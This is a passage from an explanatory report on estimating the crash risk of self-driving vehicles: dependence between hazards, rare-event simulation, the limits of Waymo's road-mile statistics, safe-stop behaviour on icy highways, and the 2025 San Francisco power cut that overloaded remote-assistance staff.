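| Failure rate of the policy after late detection | 10^−5 to 10^−3 |

The results fell into two groups of almost identical curves, separated only by the middle row of the table. A rough calculation shows why the other two quantities hardly mattered. In one of the worst cases, the policy failed 100 times as often after a late detection as after a timely one, but the car overlooked only 1 hazard in 10,000. Late detection therefore raised the accident rate by about 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. Popov and colleagues describe this as an example of defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection.

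#### The independence assumptions behind this result

The model includes one dependence, since the policy can fail more often after a late detection. But it treats each hazard independently, so a car that has just overlooked one is no more likely to overlook the next, whereas a real car in fog or glare would be. The model also has only one type of hazard, so it treats a stopped car in fog the same as one in clear air.

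In the model, the rates are constant over time, and the car's next state depends only on its present one. The model therefore treats a road that has been freezing for three hours the same as one that has just begun to freeze. The researchers chose this form because it is quick to solve, and according to the 2022 paper, the highway data would fail a formal test of fit. More elaborate models can drop these assumptions but need more data.

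Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a hazardous environment can make perception harder, and that bad perception can create hazards. They had also noted in the earlier paper that overlooked hazards may differ in kind from the rest. Such a difference could greatly change the estimated risk of a combined failure. Suppose a car overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, and an engineer who tests late detection in ordinary traffic finds that it makes a crash 100 times as likely. Late detection would then add 100/10,000, or 1 per cent, to the accident rate. But if the car's real misses are mostly of people standing in glare, late detection might make a crash 10,000 times as likely. It would then add 10,000/10,000, or 100 per cent, even though the car overlooks no more hazards than before.

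### Risk in each operating condition

In a talk in April 2026, Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, divided the whole ODD into operating conditions, between which a vehicle moves during a trip. If a share w_i of all miles falls in condition i, and a mile in that condition has an accident probability p_i, the overall accident probability per mile is

p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + … + w_np_n.

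Popov objects to the common practice of estimating only p, because p changes when the mix of conditions changes. He gives an example with five conditions and five vehicles, which together drive 500 miles without an accident. This lowers the estimated risk in every condition. But the vehicles spend a quarter of those miles in the most dangerous condition, where he had expected them to spend a tenth. With his figures, the estimate of p rises from about 2.3 to about 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles, even though nothing has gone wrong. (Real rates are far lower.)

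The same figures also give different risks for vehicles with the same software. Applying the whole fleet's accident rates to each vehicle's own mix of conditions gives an estimate of about 1.9 accidents per 1,000 miles for one vehicle and 2.6 for another. An operator that published only the fleet average would hide this difference.

The method works for a combination such as fog on ice only if the combination is listed as its own condition. Popov also suggests that an analyst may begin by treating the accident probabilities in different conditions as independent unknowns. Bad results in fog would then not raise the estimate for fog on ice, though they should. An analyst could link the two probabilities, but would have to decide how strongly.

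According to the 2025 paper, the approach should scale to tens of thousands of conditions, though the data would become too sparse long before that point. Tens of thousands is many more than eight, but far fewer than the 1.1 trillion combinations of the earlier 20-factor list. Even eight states have 56 possible transitions, and in the researchers' recordings seven of these never occurred and four occurred one to four times. Some of the seven are physically impossible, but others may only be rare.

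### Assembling vehicle risk from separate studies

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021) take a more cautious approach in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. They consider a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and must stop for stationary objects. The expected number of collisions is the expected number of objects multiplied by the probability that the car fails to stop for one. Suppose one study finds fewer than one object per 100 km, and another finds that the car misses fewer than 1 object in 1,000. The expected number of collisions is then below one per 100,000 km. If each study has 95 per cent confidence, both findings hold with at least 90 per cent confidence, whether or not the studies' errors are independent.

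Splitting the problem saves a lot of driving. In one of their examples, the aim is to show with 90 per cent confidence that the collision rate is below one per million km. About 16,000 perception tests and 26,500 km of road observations would probably be enough if the true object rate and miss rate were each half the permitted value. Showing this by driving alone would take about 2.3 million km without a collision.

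#### Dependence between images, sensors and conditions

A car approaching an object takes many images of it, and one good detection may be enough. Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not assume that errors in successive images are independent. They use only the fact that the probability of missing the object in every image cannot exceed the probability of missing it in the image where a miss is least likely. For the earlier detector, which missed a person in 1 image out of 10, the probability of missing the person for a whole second is therefore at most 1 in 10, whereas assuming independence gave 1 in 10 billion.

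They do assume independence when they want to prove that a car is unsafe. One miss is usually followed by another, so assuming independence makes the car look safer than it is. If the car fails the target even under that assumption, it is unsafe.

Friction is also a fixed value in the argument, as part of the ODD. An engineer who included ice would have to use the braking distance on ice, so the argument would fail in fog unless the car slowed down, as in the earlier stopping-distance example.

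The engineer can still overlook a different dependence when multiplying the results of the two studies. The probability of missing an object must apply to objects as they occur on the road. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest that perception data could come from laboratory experiments and object counts from public records. If the laboratory images are mostly clear but the objects appear mostly in fog, the product will be too low. Using a separate miss probability for each kind of weather would correct this, provided that the object counts also record the weather.

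They similarly suggest that once the weather and the layout of the scene are known, the remaining errors of a camera and a lidar should be almost independent. This is much safer than assuming overall independence, because the calculation already accounts for the fog that affects both sensors. But they expect real failures to come mainly from "complex and rare co-occurrences", and admit that for systems whose workings nobody understands, brute-force testing may be the only way to find some of them.

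### A numerical threshold for "reasonably foreseeable"

UN Regulation No 157 gives no number for what counts as reasonably foreseeable. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) propose one in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They sort traffic into categories, such as a car cutting in, and use recordings to estimate how often each occurs per hour. They then estimate how its parameters, such as speed and distance, are distributed. From these estimates they calculate a range of values that leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of meeting a case outside it in an hour of driving, and they count cases within the range as foreseeable.

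In De Gelder and Op den Camp's trial, which used 63 hours of data, the foreseeable range excluded a car cutting in at less than 0.81 m and a car ahead braking harder than 5.47 m/s². A car can brake at about 6.9 m/s² on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, so an ordinary emergency stop would count as unforeseeable. The researchers chose the 1 per cent threshold only as an illustration and say that a much lower value might suit a large fleet. At 1 per cent, 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would meet about 100 "unforeseeable" cases a day in each category.

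To decide what is preventable, researchers simulate a skilled and attentive human driver in many cases drawn from the same distributions. The simulated driver collided in about 1 in 300 cut-ins, after adjustment for how the cases were chosen. The 2023 version of *A Quantitative Method* adds a way to judge when enough simulations have been run.

The method accounts for dependence between the parameters of one category, because it estimates their joint distribution. If drivers who cut in closely also tend to be slow, the estimate will reflect this. The method leaves out ice and people on foot unless somebody makes them parameters or defines a category for them. De Gelder and Op den Camp warn that the data must match the ODD, and 63 hours of recordings would rarely include people on an icy highway. A combination that never appears in 63 hours could still occur as often as once in 21 hours, at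 95 per cent confidence, so its absence from the recordings is no reason to call it unforeseeable.

### Rare-event simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous combinations far faster than they occur on the road. But if it samples them at their natural rate, nearly all the simulated driving is uneventful. Estimating a crash probability p with a relative error of about ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) runs, or 100 million runs for a probability of one in a million and an error of 10 per cent.

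Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed by drawing dangerous cases more often and giving each one less weight. The weight is the case's natural probability divided by its probability under the tester's sampling. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used a program that learns which cases to draw more often. It starts with ordinary traffic, picks out the most dangerous runs, shifts its sampling towards similar ones and repeats. In tests of a learned driving system on a simulated highway, this produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary sampling.

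A wrong assumption about how often hazards coincide distorts the risk estimate through the weights. In the first section's invented figures, fog and ice coincide in 1 hour out of 500, but an analyst who assumed independence would put it at 1 in 10,000. The tester simulates 1,000 hours, half of them in fog on ice, and the car crashes in 50 of those 500.

| Assumed frequency of fog on ice | Weight of each crash | Estimated crash rate |
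|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independence) | 1/5,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 1 in 500 (true frequency) | 1/250 | 1 in 5,000 hours |

The simulated crashes are the same in both rows, but the risk differs by a factor of twenty. More runs would make a wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the result is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the natural distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. They learned driver behaviour from highway videos. An analyst estimating how often roads are icy, or how often people are on icy roads, would also need weather records and crash logs.

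Even so, a tester who keeps the records of the 50 simulated crashes can correct the weights when better data arrive, without running the simulations again. The crashes are also useful to engineers whatever their weight.

#### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) name the problem that nearly all driving data contain almost no information about dangerous events. They distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible cases grows very quickly as one adds variables. Rarity would be a problem even with a single variable. If only one moment of driving in a million is relevant to safety, a system that learns from all of them has to find a very weak signal in a lot of noise. Under certain assumptions, learning from the relevant moments alone reduces the variance of the learning signal by a factor of at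 least a million.

Someone must first identify those moments, though, and crashes alone are not enough. Liu and Feng point out that near misses are also needed, because a system has to learn from successes as well as failures.

The two curses make each other worse. Importance sampling deals with rarity, but its errors can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most testers have used it only for short scenes with few road users, such as a car cutting in, and not for events like the 130-vehicle Fort Worth pile-up. A tester can simulate the last few seconds before a car reaches the wrecks, but then needs another way to estimate how often that starting scene occurs.

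### What road miles can show

Estimating risk from miles driven on real roads requires no list of conditions, no simulator and no assumption about which hazards depend on one another. If ice leads people to walk in the road, a fleet driving there will encounter people on icy roads as often as that combination occurs. It will also encounter combinations that nobody has thought of. This is a great advantage over every method above, and some operators now have enough miles for this advantage to matter.

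Waymo reports more than 270 million miles with no driver up to the end of June 2026. Waymo gives 92 million for Phoenix, 82 million for the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million for Los Angeles, 21 million for Austin and 9 million for Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
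|---|---|---|
| With any injury | 82% | 841 |
| With an airbag deployment | 82% | 357 |
| With serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 |

The last row implies about 58 serious crashes for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo. Chance alone can hardly explain the difference, even though 3 is a small number. If the crashes were independent, the upper limit on Waymo's expected number would be nearly 8 at 95 per cent confidence, still about 87 per cent below the human figure. Quartz (2026) reported similar results for the 220 million miles to March, including 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and noted that the research was peer-reviewed.

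These results are for particular roads and weather. Analysts cited by Quartz pointed out that the vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. In an earlier edition of its page, Waymo described the human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, which excludes highways like the one in Fort Worth. All five areas have mild winters, although San Francisco is often foggy and Austin and Atlanta occasionally have ice. We can't tell from the city totals how many miles were foggy, and few can have been icy. Waymo (2023) wrote that meaningful comparisons must account for road type, weather, pedestrian density and hours of operation.

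#### How little a rare combination is tested

Suppose a vehicle meets a certain combination of hazards once in 10 million miles. A fleet then meets it about 20 times in 200 million miles. If each encounter ends in failure with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of no failures is (1 − q)^20, which is 5 per cent when q is about 14 per cent. After 20 encounters without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the vehicle fails in fewer than about one in seven encounters.

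| Combination met once in | Encounters in 200 million miles | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 200 | 1.5% |
| 10 million miles | 20 | 14% |
| 50 million miles | 4 | 53% |
| 100 million miles | 2 | 78% |

With Waymo's 270 million miles, the number of encounters rises from 20 to 27 and the limit falls from 14 to 10.5 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would take 299 encounters, or about 3 billion miles.

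This may not matter much for a single combination. A 14 per cent failure rate would mean one failure in about 72 million miles, while the human benchmark implies one serious crash in less than 5 million. The risks of many such combinations could add up, which is the heavy-tail concern. Although the total mileage is poor evidence about any one combination, it is good evidence about the average risk of all of them together, so it already limits that sum.

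The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent tests. If all 20 happened on one highway during the same foggy morning, they might even have involved the same stopped cars. In the extreme case they amount to a single test, and one success still allows a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.

#### New cities and new software

An average crash rate can mislead when an operator expands to a place with different conditions. In an invented example, a vehicle crashes once in 10 million miles on bare roads and once in 100,000 miles on ice. In a warm city, where 1 mile in 100,000 is icy, ice adds almost nothing to the crash rate. After 100 million miles there, the fleet has driven only 1,000 miles on ice and has probably had no crash on it. In a cold city, where 1 mile in 50 is icy, the same vehicle crashes about three times as often overall. The operator could have predicted this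 with Popov's formula only if it knew the crash rate on ice, which it could not have learned from its miles in the warm city.

Koopman adds in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update can make past miles less predictive. If only the latest 50 million miles apply to the current software, the 20 encounters drop to 5, and the possible failure rate rises to 45 per cent. Discarding all earlier miles would usually be too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. But to count those miles, an operator would need evidence that an update did not change how the vehicle handles the combination.

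He also objects to relying on averages even when they are accurate. In his thought experiment, automated cars reduce American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept this. People who have got out of their cars after a pile-up could similarly face a higher risk while everyone else's falls.

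#### Combining miles with tests

Miles driven give a much better estimate of how often a combination occurs than of how often a vehicle fails in it. If a fleet meets a combination 20 times in 200 million miles, and the encounters are independent, the operator can be 97.5 per cent confident that the combination occurs no more than once in about 6.5 million miles on average. The operator can then reproduce the combination on a track or in a simulator. If 368 independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate is below 1 per cent with the same confidence.

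Under the rule that Vaicenavicius and colleagues use, both limits hold with at least 95 per cent confidence. Together they put the risk below one failure in about 650 million miles. The 200 million miles without a failure would, on their own, have put it below only one in 67 million. This tenfold improvement depends on the tests resembling the real encounters. If the fleet met people on ice at dawn, in fog and between stopped cars, 368 tests with a dummy on a clear, icy track would not justify the lower limit on risk.

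## Weather limits, safe stops and remote help: the San Francisco power cut of 2025

An operator does not need to know the exact risk of a combination of hazards if its vehicles can avoid it. It can keep them in the depot in bad weather, or have them slow down, stop, or request help from a person at a control centre. These measures suit a single vehicle in trouble but are less dependable when one event affects a whole fleet, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025.

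### Where driverless vehicles operated in late 2026

Waymo runs robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too. In late November the robotaxis carried passengers only on surface streets.

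Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that two incidents led to the ban. On 5 November, three driverless cars entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The ban has no end date. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before the ban can be lifted.

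Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. It had offered freeway trips since November 2025 but paused them in May 2026, after seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes. It then recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles, changed the software and returned to freeways in July. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which gives two possible reasons why the cars entered construction zones. They might fail to recognise the zone, or they might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second reason involves a construction zone coinciding with another hazard.

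Floods have caused more interruptions than freeways. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles and tightened its weather limits. In May, it paused service in six southern cities after more cars drove into flooded streets in Atlanta, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo says that its cars can drive in heavy rain but that it may pause service if the rain is intense or flash floods are possible.

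On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after its robotaxis stopped in flooded streets and began to block traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that it paused again five days later, before the next storms arrived. According to the same article, Waymo was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions, although it had launched in Denver in September. None of these recalls and pauses concerned ice or fog. This is little evidence that the cars are safe on ice, because the fleet has driven so few icy miles.

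Driverless trucks are expanding on the roads that Waymo has left. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the developer Aurora plans to add 200 of them by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030, but mentions no weather limits for them. Federal regulators recently allowed such trucks to use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on the shoulder, instead of the warning triangles a human driver would set out behind the truck. A beacon on the truck gives approaching drivers less notice than a triangle further back, especially in fog or beyond a crest.

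### When conditions change during a trip

Pausing service before a storm is the simplest way to respect a weather limit, but forecasts are sometimes wrong. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), a report on a Swedish research project about safety arguments, distinguishes four ways to keep a vehicle within its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers can build a limit into the vehicle, such as a top speed of 60 km/h. The system can check a condition before it accepts a trip, or rely on something fixed, such as the type of road. It must measure any other condition while driving.

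An operator could use all four on the winter highway. It could cap the speed, cancel trips when freezing rain is forecast, and exclude elevated roads because they freeze early. But only the vehicle's sensors can detect a person on the carriageway or ice that forms earlier than forecast. Ice is difficult to measure because a vehicle gets most of its information about grip from braking or sliding. The maintenance crew at Fort Worth looked at the road less than an hour before the first slide and saw no moisture.

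A vehicle that detects the end of its ODD early enough can take the next exit. But if freezing rain starts when the exit is 5 km away, a car travelling at 13 m/s will spend more than six minutes outside its ODD before it gets there. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, accept that vehicles will sometimes leave their ODD despite every precaution. They count this as a residual risk that will never disappear entirely, so a safety case has to include some evidence about how the vehicle drives outside its ODD.

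If the vehicle cannot reach an exit, it has to find a minimal risk condition. The term does not specify where the vehicle should stop. Stanford CIS (2022), a centre at Stanford Law School, considers it ambiguous and recalls an earlier proposal for a hierarchy of conditions. BSI, the British standards body, gives two examples in *Minimal risk condition*. A car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder of a highway, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar might stop immediately. Draft regulatory text described by GlobalAutoRegs mentions stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space, but does not prescribe where the vehicle should end up or how it should get there.

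Manufacturers therefore have to rank the options themselves. In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because its systems can degrade in different ways. A car with ice on its radar may still be able to drive slowly to an exit using its cameras, but a car that has lost all its sensors can only brake.

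### How a safe stop can create a hazard

In Warg's truck example, the system slows the truck to a stop in its current lane if no human takes over. Stopping ends the danger that the truck will hit something, but on an icy highway it also leaves a stationary truck in the path of the traffic behind.

The earlier stopping-distance figures show how much this matters. Suppose an automated car is on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, in fog with 100 m visibility. A truck approaches from behind at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Its driver sees the car at 100 m, takes 1 second to react and brakes as hard as the ice allows. The table shows the distance the truck needs to avoid the car, depending on the car's speed.

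| Speed of the automated car | Distance the truck needs | Speed difference at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 13 m/s | 85 m | no collision |
| 10 m/s | 130 m | 8 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 224 m | 16 m/s |
| 0 m/s | 344 m | 22 m/s |

The car is safest from the truck at 13 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 100 m. Slowing further makes a collision from behind more likely and more severe. The car should therefore keep moving towards an exit if it can still see and steer, and stop in the lane only if it cannot.

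The risk of a collision also grows with the time the car spends in the lane. If it waited half an hour for a recovery crew on a road as busy as the Fort Worth toll lanes, about 420 vehicles would reach it. Even if only 1 driver in 1,000 failed to avoid it, the probability of at least one collision would be about 34 per cent. A shoulder is a better place to stop if there is one, but the left shoulder in Philadelphia was too narrow for a car, and a sliding truck can hit a car on a shoulder too.

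During the November floods in San Francisco, a Waymo idling in the middle of a road told its rider to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). This is probably good advice in a flooded street with slow traffic. It is harder to know what to tell people on an icy highway. Of the six victims at Fort Worth, two were outside their vehicles and four were inside. If a car stops because of ice, passengers who see a truck sliding towards them may get out onto the icy road, whatever the car tells them.

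An ice storm would also reach many of an operator's vehicles at about the same time. If they all have the same rule for stopping, dozens of them could stop on one city's highways within a few minutes.

### Driving slowly enough for surprises

A Swedish research group argues that a vehicle can avoid most of these situations by driving cautiously, without anyone having to list them first. Its members work at universities, the research institute RISE and in the car industry. *Disarming the Trolley Problem* (Johansson and Nilsson, 2016) contains an early form of the argument. The trolley problem is the question of whom a vehicle should hit if it cannot avoid hitting somebody. Johansson and Nilsson argue that a vehicle should estimate how well it can handle surprises and adjust its driving so that it hardly ever faces this choice.

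*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to safety requirements. Under ISO 26262, engineers must list the situations in which a fault could do harm. For an automated driving system, the paper calls such a list "both intractable and unnecessary". It is intractable because there are too many situations, and unnecessary because the vehicle's own decisions determine many of the situations it meets. In the paper's example, a fault limits braking to 4 m/s². This is dangerous for human drivers who expect stronger braking, but an automated vehicle can compensate for a known fault by slowing down and keeping a greater distance.

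The stopping-distance formula shows how this shortens the list. If a vehicle must be able to stop within a distance s, can brake at a rate a, and reacts in time t, its highest safe speed is

v = √((at)² + 2as) − at.

With a reaction time of 1 second, this gives:

| Situation | s | a | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, fog | 100 m | 6.9 m/s² | 31 m/s (111 km/h) |
| The same with faulty brakes | 100 m | 4 m/s² | 25 m/s (88 km/h) |
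| The same with good brakes and a car close behind | 100 m | 3 m/s² | 22 m/s (78 km/h) |
| Ice, fog | 100 m | 1 m/s² | 13 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Ice, people may step out 20 m ahead | 20 m | 1 m/s² | 5 m/s (19 km/h) |

Fog, glare, a crest and a parked truck all reduce s, and ice, mud and worn brakes all reduce a. A vehicle that has both values can set a safe speed without identifying what shortened its view, even for a combination of hazards that no engineer has thought of. This is the best way so far to handle the trillion combinations of the 20-factor list, at least for hazards that affect stopping.

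Warg and colleagues list outcomes instead of situations. They set a maximum frequency for each level of harm, from dented bodywork to deaths. They then divide all possible incidents into types, such as collisions with a pedestrian above 10 km/h, so that each incident belongs to exactly one type. For each level of harm, the combined contribution of all types must stay below the maximum. Unlike a list of situations, a list of outcomes can be complete, because it can include a type for everything else. Engineers still have to show that the vehicle stays below the limits, and the group expects them to analyse scenarios to do so.

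#### Traffic behind the vehicle

A cautious vehicle can be hit from behind because it brakes hard or because it drives more slowly than the traffic around it. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, studies the first problem. In the paper, a vehicle must allow for both a car behind it and a pedestrian who walks into the road. The car behind limits how hard the vehicle may brake, so the vehicle must drive more slowly to keep the risk to the pedestrian acceptable. The third row of the table shows the size of this effect with an invented braking limit of 3 m/s².

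Driving more slowly can increase the risk of being hit from behind. On ice in fog, a driver who sees an obstacle at 100 m can slow down by about 13 m/s in time to avoid hitting it. An automated car at 13 m/s is therefore safe from vehicles behind it travelling at up to 26 m/s. If a truck approaches at 30 m/s, the car would have to drive at 17 m/s or more to be safe from the truck but at 13 m/s or less to be safe from an obstacle ahead, so no speed avoids both risks. The only options are to accept one of the risks or avoid the road, and avoiding it requires somebody to know in advance that ice, fog and fast trucks are likely there at the same time.

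#### Late detection

The rule also requires the vehicle to estimate correctly how far away it can reliably detect a person, and to use that distance as s, even if it can detect larger objects from further away. If a car on ice uses an s of 100 m but detects a person only at 60 m, it hits the person at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). At Rimrock, slowing down for the glare might have saved Story, but the Tesla apparently did not register how little its cameras could see.

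A wrong estimate of grip is just as dangerous. A car that assumes ordinary winter grip, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, would choose 24 m/s in the same fog. If the road is icy, it would hit an obstacle at 21 m/s. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren say that reliably estimating what sensors and brakes can do is an unsolved research problem, particularly for perception that relies on machine learning.

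#### People who step out suddenly

A person can step out from between two stopped cars much less than 20 m ahead. To stop within 5 m, a car could be travelling at no more than 14 km/h on a dry road or 8 km/h on ice. No driver slows this much for every row of parked cars. *Automated Driving Safety* observes that even safe drivers weigh the risk of hidden pedestrians against the speed of the traffic, and proposes making this choice explicit with a numerical limit derived from accident statistics.

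The Swedish group of Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues takes much the same approach in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The vehicle adapts its driving to its own capabilities, the conditions and the known frequency of events, to keep accident and injury rates within set limits. The group tested the framework in simulation, again with a pedestrian and a following vehicle.

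Once the vehicle relies on frequencies, averages can be misleading. People probably step out between stopped cars far more often after a pile-up on ice than on an ordinary day, so a speed based on the average would be too high there. The 2025 paper assumes that engineers have considered all statistically relevant events and suggests using crash statistics to find the rare ones, but it acknowledges that some rare events have not happened yet. The group can therefore do without a full list of situations only if it has good data on how often people, ice and stopped cars occur together.

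Waymo's troubles also show that driving cautiously is not always enough. A car may be going slowly enough to stop before a row of cones or a flooded street but drive on because it does not recognise that it should stop. On the closed freeway lanes, for example, stopping distance was not the main problem.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas in 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that robotaxis stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

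A Waymo treats an intersection with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it sometimes asks a member of staff to confirm its choice. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, that it had introduced these checks in the early days of its service and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

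Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its post, Waymo does not say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so the figure cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The figure does suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, and that the trouble came from a precaution the company had added.

City officials were asking residents to stay off the roads, and Waymo paused its service. The company directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to keep the streets clear for emergency vehicles.

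### How requests for help can overwhelm the staff

The average number of staff busy with requests is the number of cars, multiplied by how often each one asks and how long an answer takes. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask once in 10 hours, and that each request occupies one helper for 2 minutes. The cars make 100 requests an hour, which take 200 minutes of work, so on average they occupy

1,000 × 2/600 ≈ 3.3 helpers.

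An operator with 10 helpers would seem well prepared. If the requests were independent, more than 10 cars would need help at the same moment less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a power cut makes every car ask once every 10 minutes. The same calculation gives

1,000 × 2/10 = 200 helpers.

If the operator has fewer than 200, cars start to queue. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then most of the fleet may be stopped. The table is based on the assumption that each car drives for 8 minutes between requests and, after making one, stops until it gets an answer.

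| Helpers | Cars driving | Cars being helped | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 200 | 0 | none |
| 100 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 50 | 200 | 50 | 750 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 950 | 190 minutes |

These figures are invented and don't describe Waymo's actual staffing. They are also slightly optimistic, since requests arrive irregularly and some cars would have to wait even with 200 helpers. But they show how a service that has run smoothly for years can fail within minutes. The operator's records from ordinary days would have shown that 10 helpers were more than enough.

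All the cars rely on the same remote helpers as a safeguard, much as the safeguards on the Ford in Philadelphia relied on the same camera and radar. Other events can strain the helpers in the same way. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, and a flood can present every car in a district with the same problem.

Remote help is even less suitable for a sudden hazard on a highway. A car that keeps driving at 13 m/s during a 2-minute request covers about 1.6 km before it gets an answer. If it stops in fog to wait, it becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. Freezing rain over a city could leave a whole fleet waiting in traffic lanes for the same few remote staff.

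### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. In the calculation, this reduces how often each car requests help. If cars in a power cut requested help once an hour instead of every 10 minutes, 1,000 of them would occupy about 33 helpers rather than 200. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures, work more closely with the city and update its training for police and firefighters.

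The update's drawback is that it removes some checks that were presumably meant to catch mistakes. It does so for power cuts, when intersections are more dangerous than usual, with dark streets, confused drivers and perhaps a police officer directing traffic by hand. The change may well be right, given that the checks were causing cars to block the streets, but to judge that, Waymo would need to know how often staff had corrected a car at a dark signal, and its post does not give this number.

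Another remedy is for remote staff to give one answer to several cars at once. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car in isolation. If the 1,000 cars are spread over 100 dark intersections, and a helper spends 2 minutes on each intersection every 10 minutes, the work takes 20 helpers instead of 200. However, a wrong answer would then affect every car at the intersection.

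An operator can also limit how many cars depend on its staff. In the example, 10 helpers can support only 50 cars that each request help every 10 minutes, so the other 950 should park as soon as the lights go out. The operator has to tell them to park while there is still room to pull over. In San Francisco, Waymo sent its cars to the kerb only after the backlog had formed. Its pause before the storms of November 2026 suggests that it now acts sooner, at least for hazards that are forecast, which power cuts are not.

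California's DMV has gained more direct ways to intervene since the power cut. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, it can place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, and police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker. It is unclear whether the power cut influenced the rules. The freeway ban that followed in November is a restriction of this kind, but it concerns the cars' behaviour at construction zones and around emergency vehicles, and Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions no requirement about remote staff. A regulator could add such a requirement fairly easily, by asking an operator to show in a drill what happens when all its cars in a city ask for help within the same ten minutes.
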